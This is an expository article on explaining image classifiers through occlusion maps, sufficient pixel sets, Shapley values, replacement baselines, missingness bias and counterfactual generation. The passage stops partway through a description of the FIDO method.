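# Occlusion and counterfactual images as explanations of vision models

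## What it means to explain one output of an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "fire engine" or "tumour". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose millions of constants are learned from labelled examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every constant, but cannot learn from them why a particular photograph was labelled "fire engine". Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply such reasons. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces its rise as a formal research field to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

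Occlusion and counterfactual images both explain a classifier's output by changing the image. Occlusion covers a region, runs the classifier again and records how far its confidence in the label falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square over photographs to find out whether a network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. A counterfactual image is a close variant of the original that the classifier labels differently. For example, an edit to a street scene might change the label from "fire engine" to "ambulance". The two methods explain different things about the output, and their results are easy to confuse.

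### Pixels, scores and labels

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each of which holds a few numbers for its colour. A photograph 224 pixels high and 224 wide has three numbers per pixel (for red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all. In symbols, the image is an array x of size H × W × C, for height, width and colour channels. A classifier is a function f that takes such an array and returns a number for each class c, called the score f_c(x). Most classifiers scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so that people can treat them as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score.

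The score carries more information than the label. An edit may lower the score for "fire engine" from 0.92 to 0.55 without changing the label. Many explanation methods therefore work with scores and condense them into an attribution map, which *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) defines as an H × W array of numbers, each giving one pixel's contribution to the score. Different methods define "contribution" differently.

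Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, and global if it concerns the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, also use "global" for explanations of a single class, such as what leads the model to classify images as bicycles. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, put explanations of classes and concepts in a middle category, "semi-local". Two categories are enough here, with "global" covering any explanation that summarises many images, including explanations of a single class.

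Explaining one output of a classifier is different from explaining its behaviour across many images. A classifier might depend on the ladder in one photograph of a fire engine and on the red paint in another, where the ladder is out of frame. A local explanation of either output would be correct but would generalise badly. An average over a thousand fire engines might give paint and ladder equal weight, which would not describe how the classifier handled either photograph.

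### Three questions about one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a red fire engine parked outside a brick station, and a classifier gives "fire engine" a score of 0.92. Someone who asks for an explanation could want any of three things.

An explanation can identify where in the picture the evidence lies, such as in the vehicle rather than the station door or the road. Sometimes the location is enough. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes classifiers that recognised horse pictures by a copyright watermark common in that category. A map that highlights the watermark and not the horse is enough to show that such a classifier is unreliable, because a watermark has no proper bearing on whether a picture shows a horse. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

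A map that highlights a vehicle does not show whether its red paint, boxy outline, ladder or lettering led to the label, because the highlighted pixels carry all of these properties. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes the same problem with bird species. The maps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look almost identical, and the viewer can only guess whether colour, texture or the shape of a body part led to the label. A concept is a property that a person can name, like "red" or "striped", and it need not have its own location in the image. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that distinct features may occupy exactly the same region, and that others, such as lighting or overall image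 quality, depend on the entire grid of pixels.

The answer to the question *what would have to differ for another label?* is a change to the image. Painting the fire engine white might change its label to "ambulance", or the paint might make no difference and the label might change only when the ladder is removed. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between attribution methods, which identify the features that support the current prediction, and counterfactual methods, which identify what would need to change for the prediction to change.

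The two kinds of explanation differ most when a label means that something is absent. Kelly and colleagues show a brain scan that a classifier labelled "no tumour" even though it contains one. No region of the scan holds the evidence for an absence, so an auditor learns little by covering regions one by one. An edited scan that the same classifier labels "tumour" is more useful because it shows a change that would have been enough to alter the label.

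Such an answer is rarely the only one, however. If new paint and a missing ladder would each change the label of the fire engine, a single altered picture shows only one of these changes. Covert and colleagues see this as an advantage of removal methods, because showing how much each feature matters takes many counterfactuals, whereas a method that removes features can summarise many trials in one set of numbers.

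### Intervention and correlation

All three questions are about what makes a difference to the score. Observation alone cannot answer them, because a correlation shows only which things occur together. An intervention means setting something to a chosen value, leaving the rest unchanged, and recording the result.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference with bicycles and cars. In their imagined training set the presence of a car and the presence of a bicycle have a correlation of 0.8, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. To put numbers on it, let half the photographs contain a car and half a bicycle, and let the classifier be perfect, with a bicycle score of 1 for every bicycle and 0 otherwise. A correlation of 0.8 then means that 90% of the photographs with a car also contain a bicycle, against 10% of those without. The comparison by observation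 gives

average bicycle score with a car − average bicycle score without a car = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8,

which makes cars look decisive. Now erase the cars from the photographs and run the classifier again. Every bicycle score stays where it was, and the difference is zero. Statisticians call the error in the first comparison confounding: two concepts occur together in the data, and one appears to have the influence that belongs to the other.

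In causal notation, the second comparison uses do(car = 0), which means that someone removed the car rather than selected photographs that happened to lack one. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention as an assignment that also breaks the variable's dependence on its own causes. Erasing cars by hand does this, because whether a photograph contains a car then no longer depends on the kind of street, which also affects whether bicycles are present.

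Sani and colleagues base explanation on interventions, following the philosopher James Woodward, for whom explanations answer what-would-have-been-different questions. On this view, X helps to explain Y if, in suitable conditions, some intervention on X changes Y. Their example is a flagpole and its shadow. The correlation between the pole's height and the shadow's length is the same in both directions, but only the height explains the length, because making the pole taller lengthens the shadow, while lengthening the shadow doesn't change the pole.

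Image classifiers are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment. Anyone with access to f can change some pixel values, hold the others fixed, and compute the scores again, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's life with one habit changed. Goyal and colleagues note that the pixels of a given image determine the output, so confounding does not arise in most local explanations. They add that it may return when the new pixel values come from a model of the data.

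Intervening on a concept is much harder than changing pixels. Goyal and colleagues ask how the concept "male" affects a classifier for "doctor". The ideal experiment would replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position, and change nothing else. No entry in the pixel array corresponds to "male", so a person or a program has to produce the second picture.

### What moves the score and what makes the label true

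Intervening on the picture shows what causes the classifier's output, not what causes the label to be true. Goyal and colleagues describe a chain in which objects, backgrounds, lighting and camera settings produce an image, and the image produces a score. The first step is complicated and largely unknown, but an explanation of the output concerns the second, which is f itself and which an investigator can run at will.

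Bjøru and colleagues state that the image always causes the prediction, but that it is rarely meaningful to treat the image as a cause of the true attribute. Painting the fire engine out of the photograph may reduce the score to zero, but it doesn't change whether a fire engine was there. Models of other kinds of data show the same asymmetry. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) uses the textbook example of ice-cream sales and drownings, in which raising the sales figure in the input raises the predicted number of drownings even though ice-cream sales don't cause drownings.

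What makes a face smile can differ from what makes a classifier label it "smiling". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows counterfactual images meant to change a classifier's output from "not smiling" to "smiling". One alters the mouth so that the person smiles. Another leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more opaque. The study calls this second image a "false" counterfactual, and it does misrepresent how a face comes to smile, but it may be the more valuable evidence about the classifier. If the more opaque watermark does raise the "smiling" score, the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the classifier responds to, and the fault lies in the classifier.

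Kelly and colleagues take this view of medical images. They hold that an audit should reveal when a small edit with no medical meaning changes the classifier's output from "healthy" to "diseased". Afroogh and colleagues worry more about how people read such explanations. They argue that these explanations by default concern the model and not the world, but that talk of "reasons" and "decision factors" in a hospital invites doctors to draw conclusions about disease. That worry remains even when the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model.

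### Data distributions and generators

The function f returns scores for any array of the right size, including random noise, but it was trained only on certain images. The data distribution is the range of images from which the training examples came, with their relative frequencies. For example, it may contain many fire engines in daylight, fewer at night, and hardly any with a grey square across the middle. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes this distribution as unknown and complex, accessible only through a finite set of samples. Every explanation by intervention gives the classifier an edited image, which may fall outside the distribution. Good results on ordinary photographs don't guarantee that the classifier will perform well on such an image.

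A generator is a model that learns an approximation of the data distribution from examples and produces new, realistic images from it. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) reviews the main types. Variational autoencoders learn to compress images into short codes and rebuild images from them. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train an image-producing network against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real photographs. Diffusion models learn to turn noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. A generator can fill in the region that an occlusion experiment has removed, and it can also produce a counterfactual image, such as the one of the female doctor in the male doctor's coat. Tendencies the generator learned from its own training can end up in the explanation.

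### The word "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has different meanings in different papers, which can mislead readers. In the theory of causation, a counterfactual is a claim about how a case that has already happened would have gone otherwise. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the example "Would my headache have subsided, if I had taken an aspirin?" and distinguishes it from "If I take an aspirin now, will my headache subside?", which asks about an intervention. Answering the counterfactual question requires both the facts of the case and a model of how the causes work. In explainable AI, a counterfactual usually means an example that is similar to the original but has a different prediction. Because of this conflict, Bjøru and colleagues call these examples "contrastive" explanations instead.

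Some authors also describe occlusion as counterfactual. Covert and colleagues call the removal of features "subtractive counterfactual reasoning", a psychologists' term for imagining an event away to judge its influence. Wan and colleagues apply "counterfactual" more broadly, to all perturbation of the input, such as laying a grey square over a photograph, as well as to images from generators. They reserve "intervention" for changes to a network's internal representations or its training. *DocVCE* (2025), a paper on classifiers of document images, instead classifies perturbation as feature attribution and treats counterfactual explanation as a separate type.

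Occlusion and the search for a counterfactual image follow different procedures. Occlusion makes a chosen change and measures its effect on the score, while the search starts from a different label and looks for a change that produces it. There is a case for calling both counterfactual, since an occluded photograph also answers a what-if question, but that usage hides the difference. From here on, "occlusion" means covering or replacing a region and recording the change in score, even if the label also changes. "Removal-based explanation" is Covert and colleagues' name for the larger family of methods that use the scores a model gives when parts of the input are missing. A "counterfactual image" is an altered version of an image, close to the original, that the classifier labels differently. "Intervention" keeps its ordinary causal sense of setting something and recording the result, so occlusion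 and the counterfactual image are both interventions on the classifier's input.

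## What an occlusion map measures

An occlusion map shows how much a model's score drops when each part of an image is covered in turn. When two regions carry the same evidence, these drops don't correctly measure the importance of each region, although people usually read them that way.

### The sliding grey square

For *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus trained a network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. To map one photograph, they recorded the score of the correct class at every position of their grey square. The number for a region R is the score of the whole image minus the score with R replaced:

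a(R) = f_c(x) − f_c(x with R replaced by grey).

A large positive number means that the score fell sharply when R was occluded. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the remaining score instead of the drop, so their maps show the same information with the colours reversed.

This invented example divides the fire engine photograph, which scored 0.92, into nine cells. Each entry shows the score with that cell covered, followed by the drop in brackets.

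| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.92 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.02) | 0.91 (0.01) |
| Centre | 0.88 (0.04) | 0.37 (0.55) | 0.60 (0.32) |
| Bottom | 0.91 (0.01) | 0.80 (0.12) | 0.93 (−0.01) |

The middle cell, which holds the cab, matters most by this measure, and the cell to its right, with the ladder, comes second. Covering the bottom right corner raised the score by 0.01, so whatever was there counted slightly against "fire engine". The nine drops add up to 1.06, more than the full score of 0.92, so they can't be shares of it.

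A map with only nine cells is crude. A finer map might use a square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224 × 224 pixel image. That gives 25 × 25 = 625 positions, and each takes one run of the classifier. The size of the square also limits what the map can show. A small square may leave enough of the ladder visible to keep the score high, while a large one may hide the ladder and the cab together.

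Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the most probable label for each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions, but it became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to lettering on the car, yet the score for the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. Someone who inspected only that feature would have wrongly concluded that the classification depended most on the lettering.

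### What a score drop establishes

The drop of 0.55 for the middle cell measures how this classifier's score changes when a grey patch covers that part of this photograph. Anyone who can send images to a company's classifier and read the scores can make an occlusion map. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, contrast such methods with those that use gradients, which need access to the network's parameters.

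Occlusion doesn't need a second model if it replaces the hidden region with a fixed value such as grey, so no other network can influence the result. Kelly and colleagues object to counterfactual images from generators because using them means explaining one opaque model with another.

However, Abhishek and Kamath point out that because networks are non-linear, a result holds only for "the exact subset and modification" tested. A black patch in the same place might produce a different drop. The drops of 0.55 and 0.32 also don't imply that covering both cells would lower the score by 0.87. That would take another query to determine, because the score could fall close to zero, or only to 0.37 if the ladder contributes nothing once the cab is covered.

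### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert and colleagues describe 26 removal-based explanation methods, including occlusion, in terms of three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. The choices are independent, so a method can combine any removal technique with any summary technique.

Let D be the set of all d regions into which an image is divided, and let u(S) be the classifier's score when only the regions in a subset S are visible. Occlusion gives region i the value u(D) − u(D without i). Other well-known methods query the classifier on other subsets and combine the scores differently.

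| Method | What replaces the removed pixels | How it summarises the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A fixed value (grey) | Drop when one region is missing |
| LIME | A fixed value, such as grey | Weights of a simple additive model fitted to many partly covered images |
| RISE | A fixed value (zero) | Average score over random masks that leave the pixel visible |
| Meaningful perturbation | Blur | A small set of pixels whose removal makes the score low |
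| SHAP | Values drawn from the data, averaged | Shapley value |

All five measure the score of one class on one image, which is also a choice. CXPlain, another method in the survey, also removes regions one at a time, but it measures the model's error against the true label. This shows whether a region makes the output more or less correct. A drop in the score for "fire engine" can't show that unless someone knows that the photograph contains one.

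Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values are closely related. Covert and colleagues prove that LIME's additive model returns the same numbers as occlusion if it is fitted only to the full image and the images that lack one region, with no penalty on its weights. With a different weighting of the covered images, it returns Shapley values. For nine cells, occlusion takes ten runs of the classifier, while an exact Shapley value takes one for each of the 2⁹ = 512 combinations of covered cells. For 49 cells, there are more than 560 trillion combinations, so practical methods sample them.

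### Removal as a test of causes

Covert and colleagues also suggest that so many researchers arrived at the same idea because subtractive counterfactuals are part of everyday thinking. If a driver died in a crash after taking an unusual road home, for example, friends will say that the usual road would have been safe. In philosophy, John Stuart Mill's method of difference uses the same reasoning. If two cases differ in only one respect and the outcome occurs in only one of them, that difference is a cause of the outcome or part of one.

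Occlusion meets Mill's condition, since only the pixels in R change. But even with better control, the method of difference can't detect a cause if a second cause would produce the same outcome in its absence.

The theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event caused another, has to handle such cases. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) includes examples of arsonists who drop matches. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, and either match alone would have burned the forest. Removing either one would not have prevented the fire, but anyone would still say the matches had something to do with it.

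### Two regions with the same evidence

The same thing can happen inside a photograph. Suppose region A contains the fire engine's ladder and region B contains the lettering on its side. One possible classifier gives a score of 1 if either region is visible, while another gives a score of 1 only if both are.

| Visible regions | Score if either suffices | Score if the classifier needs both |
|---|---|---|
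| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Occlusion compares the last row with the rows above it. If either region alone is enough, covering A lowers the score by 1 − 1 = 0, and so does covering B. The map is blank, although the two regions together account for the whole score. If the classifier needs both, each drop is 1 − 0 = 1.

A blank map is therefore ambiguous, because it would look the same if neither region mattered and the score came from somewhere else. Covert and colleagues warn that correlated features can each receive values near zero even when they matter a great deal together.

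Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team, avoid the blank map. Imagine the regions appearing one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each region with the average rise in score when it appears. With two regions there are two orders, so A receives

½ × [u(A) − u(none)] + ½ × [u(A and B) − u(B)].

If either region suffices, A's Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If the classifier needs both regions, it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. B's value is the same as A's in each case, so Shapley values can't distinguish the two classifiers.

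More computation would not help, because the result follows from two properties that make Shapley values attractive. The values must add up to the difference between the score of the full image and the score with everything removed, which is 1 here, and two regions with identical effects must receive equal values. Each region must therefore receive one half. A third classifier, which adds 0.5 for each visible region, would give the same values.

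RISE distinguishes a classifier that needs only one of the two regions from a classifier that needs both, but it also gives nonzero values to irrelevant regions. If each region is visible half the time, region A gets a value of 1 for the first classifier and ½ for the second. An irrelevant patch of sky gets ¾ and ¼ respectively, because RISE averages the classifier's scores over images where the sky is visible and doesn't subtract the average over images where it is hidden.

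The numbers in the two-region case differ even though each was computed correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually the wrong question. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

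*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) defines a score that handles this case. A pixel counts as a cause if covering it changes the label, sometimes only after covering other pixels that don't change the label by themselves. If k is the smallest number of other pixels required, the pixel's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). When the same formula is applied to whole regions, the ladder scores ½ if either the ladder or the lettering is enough for the label, because the lettering has to be covered first. The ladder scores 1 if the classifier needs both, and an irrelevant region scores 0.

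With four regions, though, the ambiguity returns. Suppose one classifier requires at least one wheel, front or rear, and either the ladder or the warning lights. Another requires either both wheels or both the ladder and the lights. Under both classifiers, each region has an occlusion drop of 0, a Shapley value of ¼ and a responsibility of ½. A map has only one number per region, so it cannot show the classifier's score for every combination of regions. An investigator has to look at those scores to find out which rule the classifier follows.

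### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

One reply to redundancy is to give up numbers and list sets of pixels. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define three kinds:

- A sufficient set keeps the original label when every other pixel is masked.
- A necessary set changes the label when its pixels are masked and the rest of the image stays as it was.
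- A complete set is both sufficient and necessary.

Each sufficient set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it is sufficient. It does not have to be the smallest sufficient set in the whole image, so one photograph can have several.

If either the ladder or the lettering is enough for the classifier, each is a sufficient set by itself, and the only necessary set contains both. If the classifier needs both, each is a necessary set by itself, and the only sufficient set contains both. The complete set is the ladder plus the lettering in either case, so it can't distinguish the two rules, but a full list of the sufficient sets can. Such a list also distinguishes the two four-region classifiers, because the first has four sufficient pairs, each with one wheel and one other part, and the second has only two.

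Even when some of a photograph's pixels are enough for a label, revealing more of the photograph can change that label. A classifier is called monotonic if this never happens, and Kelly and Chockler show that image classifiers are not monotonic. In one photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "adolescent newt", although the classifier labels the whole photograph "ladybug". Calling a set of pixels sufficient therefore means only that they produce the label when everything else is masked.

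A sufficient set can also keep the label with a very low score. Kelly and Chockler's photograph of a washbasin scores 0.6, but its sufficient set scores only 0.04, which is still the highest of any class. They therefore let the user set a minimum score as a fraction of the original. A complete set for the same photograph scores 0.757, more than the full image, so some of the remaining pixels must lower the score. When that set is masked, the network labels the picture "toilet seat". The new label can be informative. A photograph of a colobus monkey was labelled "guenon", another kind of monkey, once the muzzle was masked, which suggests that the network used the muzzle to tell the species apart.

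Across three networks and three image collections, the sufficient sets, which are enough to obtain the label, covered about 4% of the image on average. Reproducing the label's original score as well took about 53% of the image.

### How ReX finds a sufficient set

Kelly and Chockler prove that finding such sets exactly is intractable, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Their results come from ReX, an open-source program that approximates the answer. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe the search:

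1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask every combination of the rectangles and run the classifier on each result.
3. Keep the combinations that preserve the label, split their rectangles into four again, and repeat until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels.
4. Start again from other random splits, usually 20 in all, and average the results into a ranking of pixels.
5. Beginning with a fully masked image, restore pixels in the order of the ranking until the original label returns.

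If the label depends on two rectangles together, ReX leaves one intact while it splits the other. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Kelly and Chockler report about six seconds per image for two of their three networks.

The ranking again uses responsibility, but Chockler and colleagues now define it as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the pixel. Applied to regions instead of pixels, this definition gives the ladder and the lettering a responsibility of 1 each if either suffices and ½ each if the classifier needs both, which reverses the earlier figures. Anyone who compares responsibility maps from different papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

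One photograph analysed with ReX shows a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. After 30 random splits, the ranking has a peak on each side of the person. The rear tyre alone is enough for the label "bus". ReX also finds a second sufficient set, the front tyre and a small piece of the rear one. A reader who saw only the first set would not learn that most of the rear tyre is dispensable.

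The sets that ReX returns are sufficient, because the program checks the final image against the classifier, but they may not be minimal. The search also assumes that the most influential pixels lie inside influential rectangles, so it could miss an influential pixel isolated in an otherwise unimportant area. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can happen, especially with adversarial images (those altered to mislead the classifier), but say they do not encounter it in practice.

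### Structured attention graphs

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, aimed to show people several sufficient sets at once. They divided each image into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the original score, a stricter test than requiring only that the label stay the same. In 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs they examined, a group of at most ten patches, about a fifth of the image, was enough.

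The paper reports an average of about two such groups per image when the groups share no patch, and about five when two groups may share one patch. The first average fits poorly with the paper's own breakdown, in which 79% of images have a single group and only 15% have two. This redundancy clearly exists, but how common it is remains uncertain.

A structured attention graph starts from up to three sufficient groups of patches that overlap as little as possible. Below each group it shows the versions with one patch removed, each with its score, then the versions with two removed, and so on. A branch stops once the score falls below 40%. The reader can see that either of two groups is enough, and which patch inside a group the score depends on. Shitole and colleagues treat the graph as a logical formula, "these patches together, or those patches together". This assumes that the classifier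 is monotonic, which they call reasonable, but the ladybird image whose label changed to newt is a counterexample.

A user study tested structured attention graphs with 60 engineering students in three groups. Each student saw ten photographs and, for each one, two versions with different parts covered, and chose the version they thought the classifier would score higher. One group had the graphs, and the other two had ordinary attribution maps, made by Grad-CAM for one group and I-GOS for the other. Students with the graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM, 5.4 for I-GOS and an expected five from guessing. Unlike the other groups, they were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but they took longer to answer.

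Part of the advantage may have come from the interface, which highlighted the relevant parts of the graph when a student clicked on an answer. Shitole and colleagues checked this with 40 more students. Scores fell significantly without the highlighting, or with only the top row of the graph. Students still scored higher with the unhighlighted graph than with either attribution map, so the combinations were useful. However, the questions suited the graphs, because they asked about covered versions of a photograph and the graphs consist of covered versions with their scores. No question asked what property of a patch, such as its colour or shape, had raised the score.

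## What replaces the removed pixels

A classifier can't run on an image with missing pixels, so removing a region means replacing its pixels with other values. The classifier processes the new pixels in the same way as the old ones. A drop in the score can therefore come from the loss of the original content or from the content that replaced it, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

Covert and colleagues require removal to make the score depend only on the visible pixels, so two photographs that differ only inside the hidden region must receive the same score. Black and grey patches meet this condition, but blur doesn't because it computes the new pixels from the original ones. Blurring removes fine detail such as lettering but leaves large shapes and colours, such as the outline of a mountain or the red of a fire engine.

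### Removing information without producing a strange image

A good replacement value should remove the evidence in a region and still leave an image that resembles the training data. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) checked both requirements for 11 replacement values, including zero, the dataset's average colour, a random colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. They measured the remaining information by how high the classifier's raw scores stayed as they replaced more of the image. They measured resemblance to the training data by the altered image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation.

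None of the 11 replacement values did well on both measures. The values that removed more information about the object also moved the image further from the data distribution.

Picard and colleagues also gave a network images that contained only the replacement value. An image without information should produce roughly equal scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but for many of the values the network confidently predicted a particular class. People see a plain grey patch as covering something, but the network processes it like any other input, so it may count for or against any class.

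The choice of replacement value also affects tests of attribution maps. In a common test called Deletion, researchers overwrite pixels step by step, starting with those the map ranks highest, and record how quickly the network's score falls. Insertion starts from a fully overwritten image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. When Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods by Deletion, the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value. The Insertion ranking was steadier, but about 80% of the Insertion score came from images far outside the data distribution, so it mostly reflected how the network handles such images. The sufficient sets that Kelly and Chockler found raise the same concern, because when a set covers 4% of an image, the network is labeling a picture that is 96% mask.

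The problem also affects classifiers much simpler than neural networks, such as one that multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose pixel A has value 0.9 and weight 1, and pixel B has value 0.1 and weight 3. Setting A to zero changes the score by 0.9 and setting B to zero changes it by 0.3, so A looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by an average of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so B looks more important. Picard and colleagues prove that even for classifiers this simple, the attribution method that does best on Deletion depends on the replacement value.

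They propose computing a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the values that enter the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The images for nine networks looked very different, so what counts as empty seems to depend on the network. This replacement balanced the two requirements better than the other 11, although the optimiser may not have found the best image.

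### Missingness bias

If replacement pixels consistently push a model's output towards one class, they distort every score in an occlusion map in the same direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study this distortion, known as missingness bias. In one of their examples, a network that detects brain tumours correctly labelled a whole scan "tumor", but when they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, black patches pushed the output towards "healthy" even when the central patches, where tumours are most likely, stayed uncovered.

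Suppose a scan has a tumour score of 0.90, and any black patch lowers it to 0.70, whatever the patch covers. An occlusion map then assigns 0.20 to every patch, including those over the empty corners of the scan.

The usual measure of missingness bias compares how often the classifier assigns each label to whole images and to masked ones. If p_c is the share of whole images with label c and q_c is the share of masked images with that label, the bias is

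the sum over all labels of q_c × log(q_c / p_c).

The bias is zero when the shares are equal. If the classifier labels half of the whole scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If masking changed ten labels from "tumor" to "healthy" and ten from "healthy" to "tumor", the shares would not change and the bias would be zero.

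Earlier remedies retrain the network on masked images or change its architecture, but Sridhar and colleagues adjust only its output. Their correction, MCal, replaces the list of raw class scores z with Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. They fit W and b to pairs of whole and masked images, so that the corrected scores for the masked image favour the label the network gave the whole image. For four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers, and fitting always finds the best values for the data. The bias grows with the share of the image that is hidden, so they fit a separate correction for each share.

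On one set of medical images, the correction reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while filling the patches with the average colour reduced it only to 0.097. Retraining the network did better on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007. The correction also improved LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans, in that the network retained more of its original confidence when everything except their highest-ranked patches was masked.

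MCal has limits as a way to repair explanations. With 1,000 classes it needs about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can then overfit. It also learns to return the whole image's label even when the mask covers the tumour. A map made with corrected scores describes the network plus the correction, which is a slightly different classifier from the original network.

### Averaging over what could have been there

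Instead of choosing one replacement value, an investigator can average the score over many. Covert and colleagues show that if the scores are to behave as probabilities, the data distribution determines how to take this average. A classifier's score estimates the probability of a label given the whole image. The score for a partly hidden image should then estimate the probability of the label given the visible part. By the laws of probability, that can only be

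F(visible part) = average of f over all ways to complete the image, each weighted by how likely it is given the visible part.

The conditional average is the model's average score over images that match the visible pixels, and it is the only choice consistent with a given data distribution. Suppose an investigator hides the cell with the ladder in the photograph of the fire engine. Among images that match the other eight cells, 80% have a ladder there and score 0.92, and 20% have a bare roof and score 0.52. The conditional average is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.84, so the score drops by only 0.08, compared with 0.32 for a grey patch. The rest of the picture makes a ladder likely, so hiding it removes little information.

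Replacing pixels with a constant value such as black is consistent with a distribution in which every pixel always has that value, but no collection of photographs has such a distribution. Replacing pixels with their average value roughly approximates the conditional average. The approximation would be exact if pixels were independent of one another and the classifier were linear, but pixels in photographs are dependent and neural networks are nonlinear.

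With the conditional average, a feature that the classifier never uses can look important because it carries information about a feature that the classifier does use. This is a serious drawback, which Covert and colleagues acknowledge.

A hypothetical classifier returns 1 if a vehicle has a ladder and 0 if it doesn't. Half of all vehicles in the data have a ladder, but 90% of those with lettering on the side do. For a photograph that shows both, the conditional average is 0.5 when both are hidden and rises to 0.9 when the lettering is revealed, even though the classifier ignores lettering. The table compares conditional averaging with a grey patch, which the classifier treats as "no ladder", and with patches cut from randomly chosen photographs.

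| Replacement | Occlusion, ladder | Occlusion, lettering | Shapley value, ladder | Shapley value, lettering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over random photographs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional average | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With the conditional average, the lettering receives a Shapley value of 0.2, two thirds of the ladder's, although the ladder alone determines the output. Plain occlusion gives the lettering no credit, because it hides one region at a time and hiding an unused region never changes the score. But it gives the ladder only 0.1. The confounding that Goyal and colleagues warned about has returned, because the replacement pixels now follow the correlations in the data.

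Patches from random photographs give the lettering a score of zero under both methods. However, they produce collages outside the data distribution, such as a fire engine with a piece of sky where its ladder was. Covert and colleagues recommend choosing a method by purpose. The conditional average is suited to finding out what information the features carry, for example whether a model's output depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute. A method that breaks the correlations between features may be better for learning how the model calculates its output.

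### How FIDO fills the gap

Nobody can compute the conditional average for photographs exactly, because that would require knowing every plausible way to complete every partly hidden picture. A generator can supply examples of such completions instead. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used one in a method called FIDO, short for "fill in the dropout". "Dropout" here means hiding pixels at random. The method searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the score for a class high when the generator fills in everything else:

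1. Give every pixel a probability of staying visible, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of random masks from these probabilities.
3. For each mask, have the generator fill in the hidden pixels on the basis of the visible ones.
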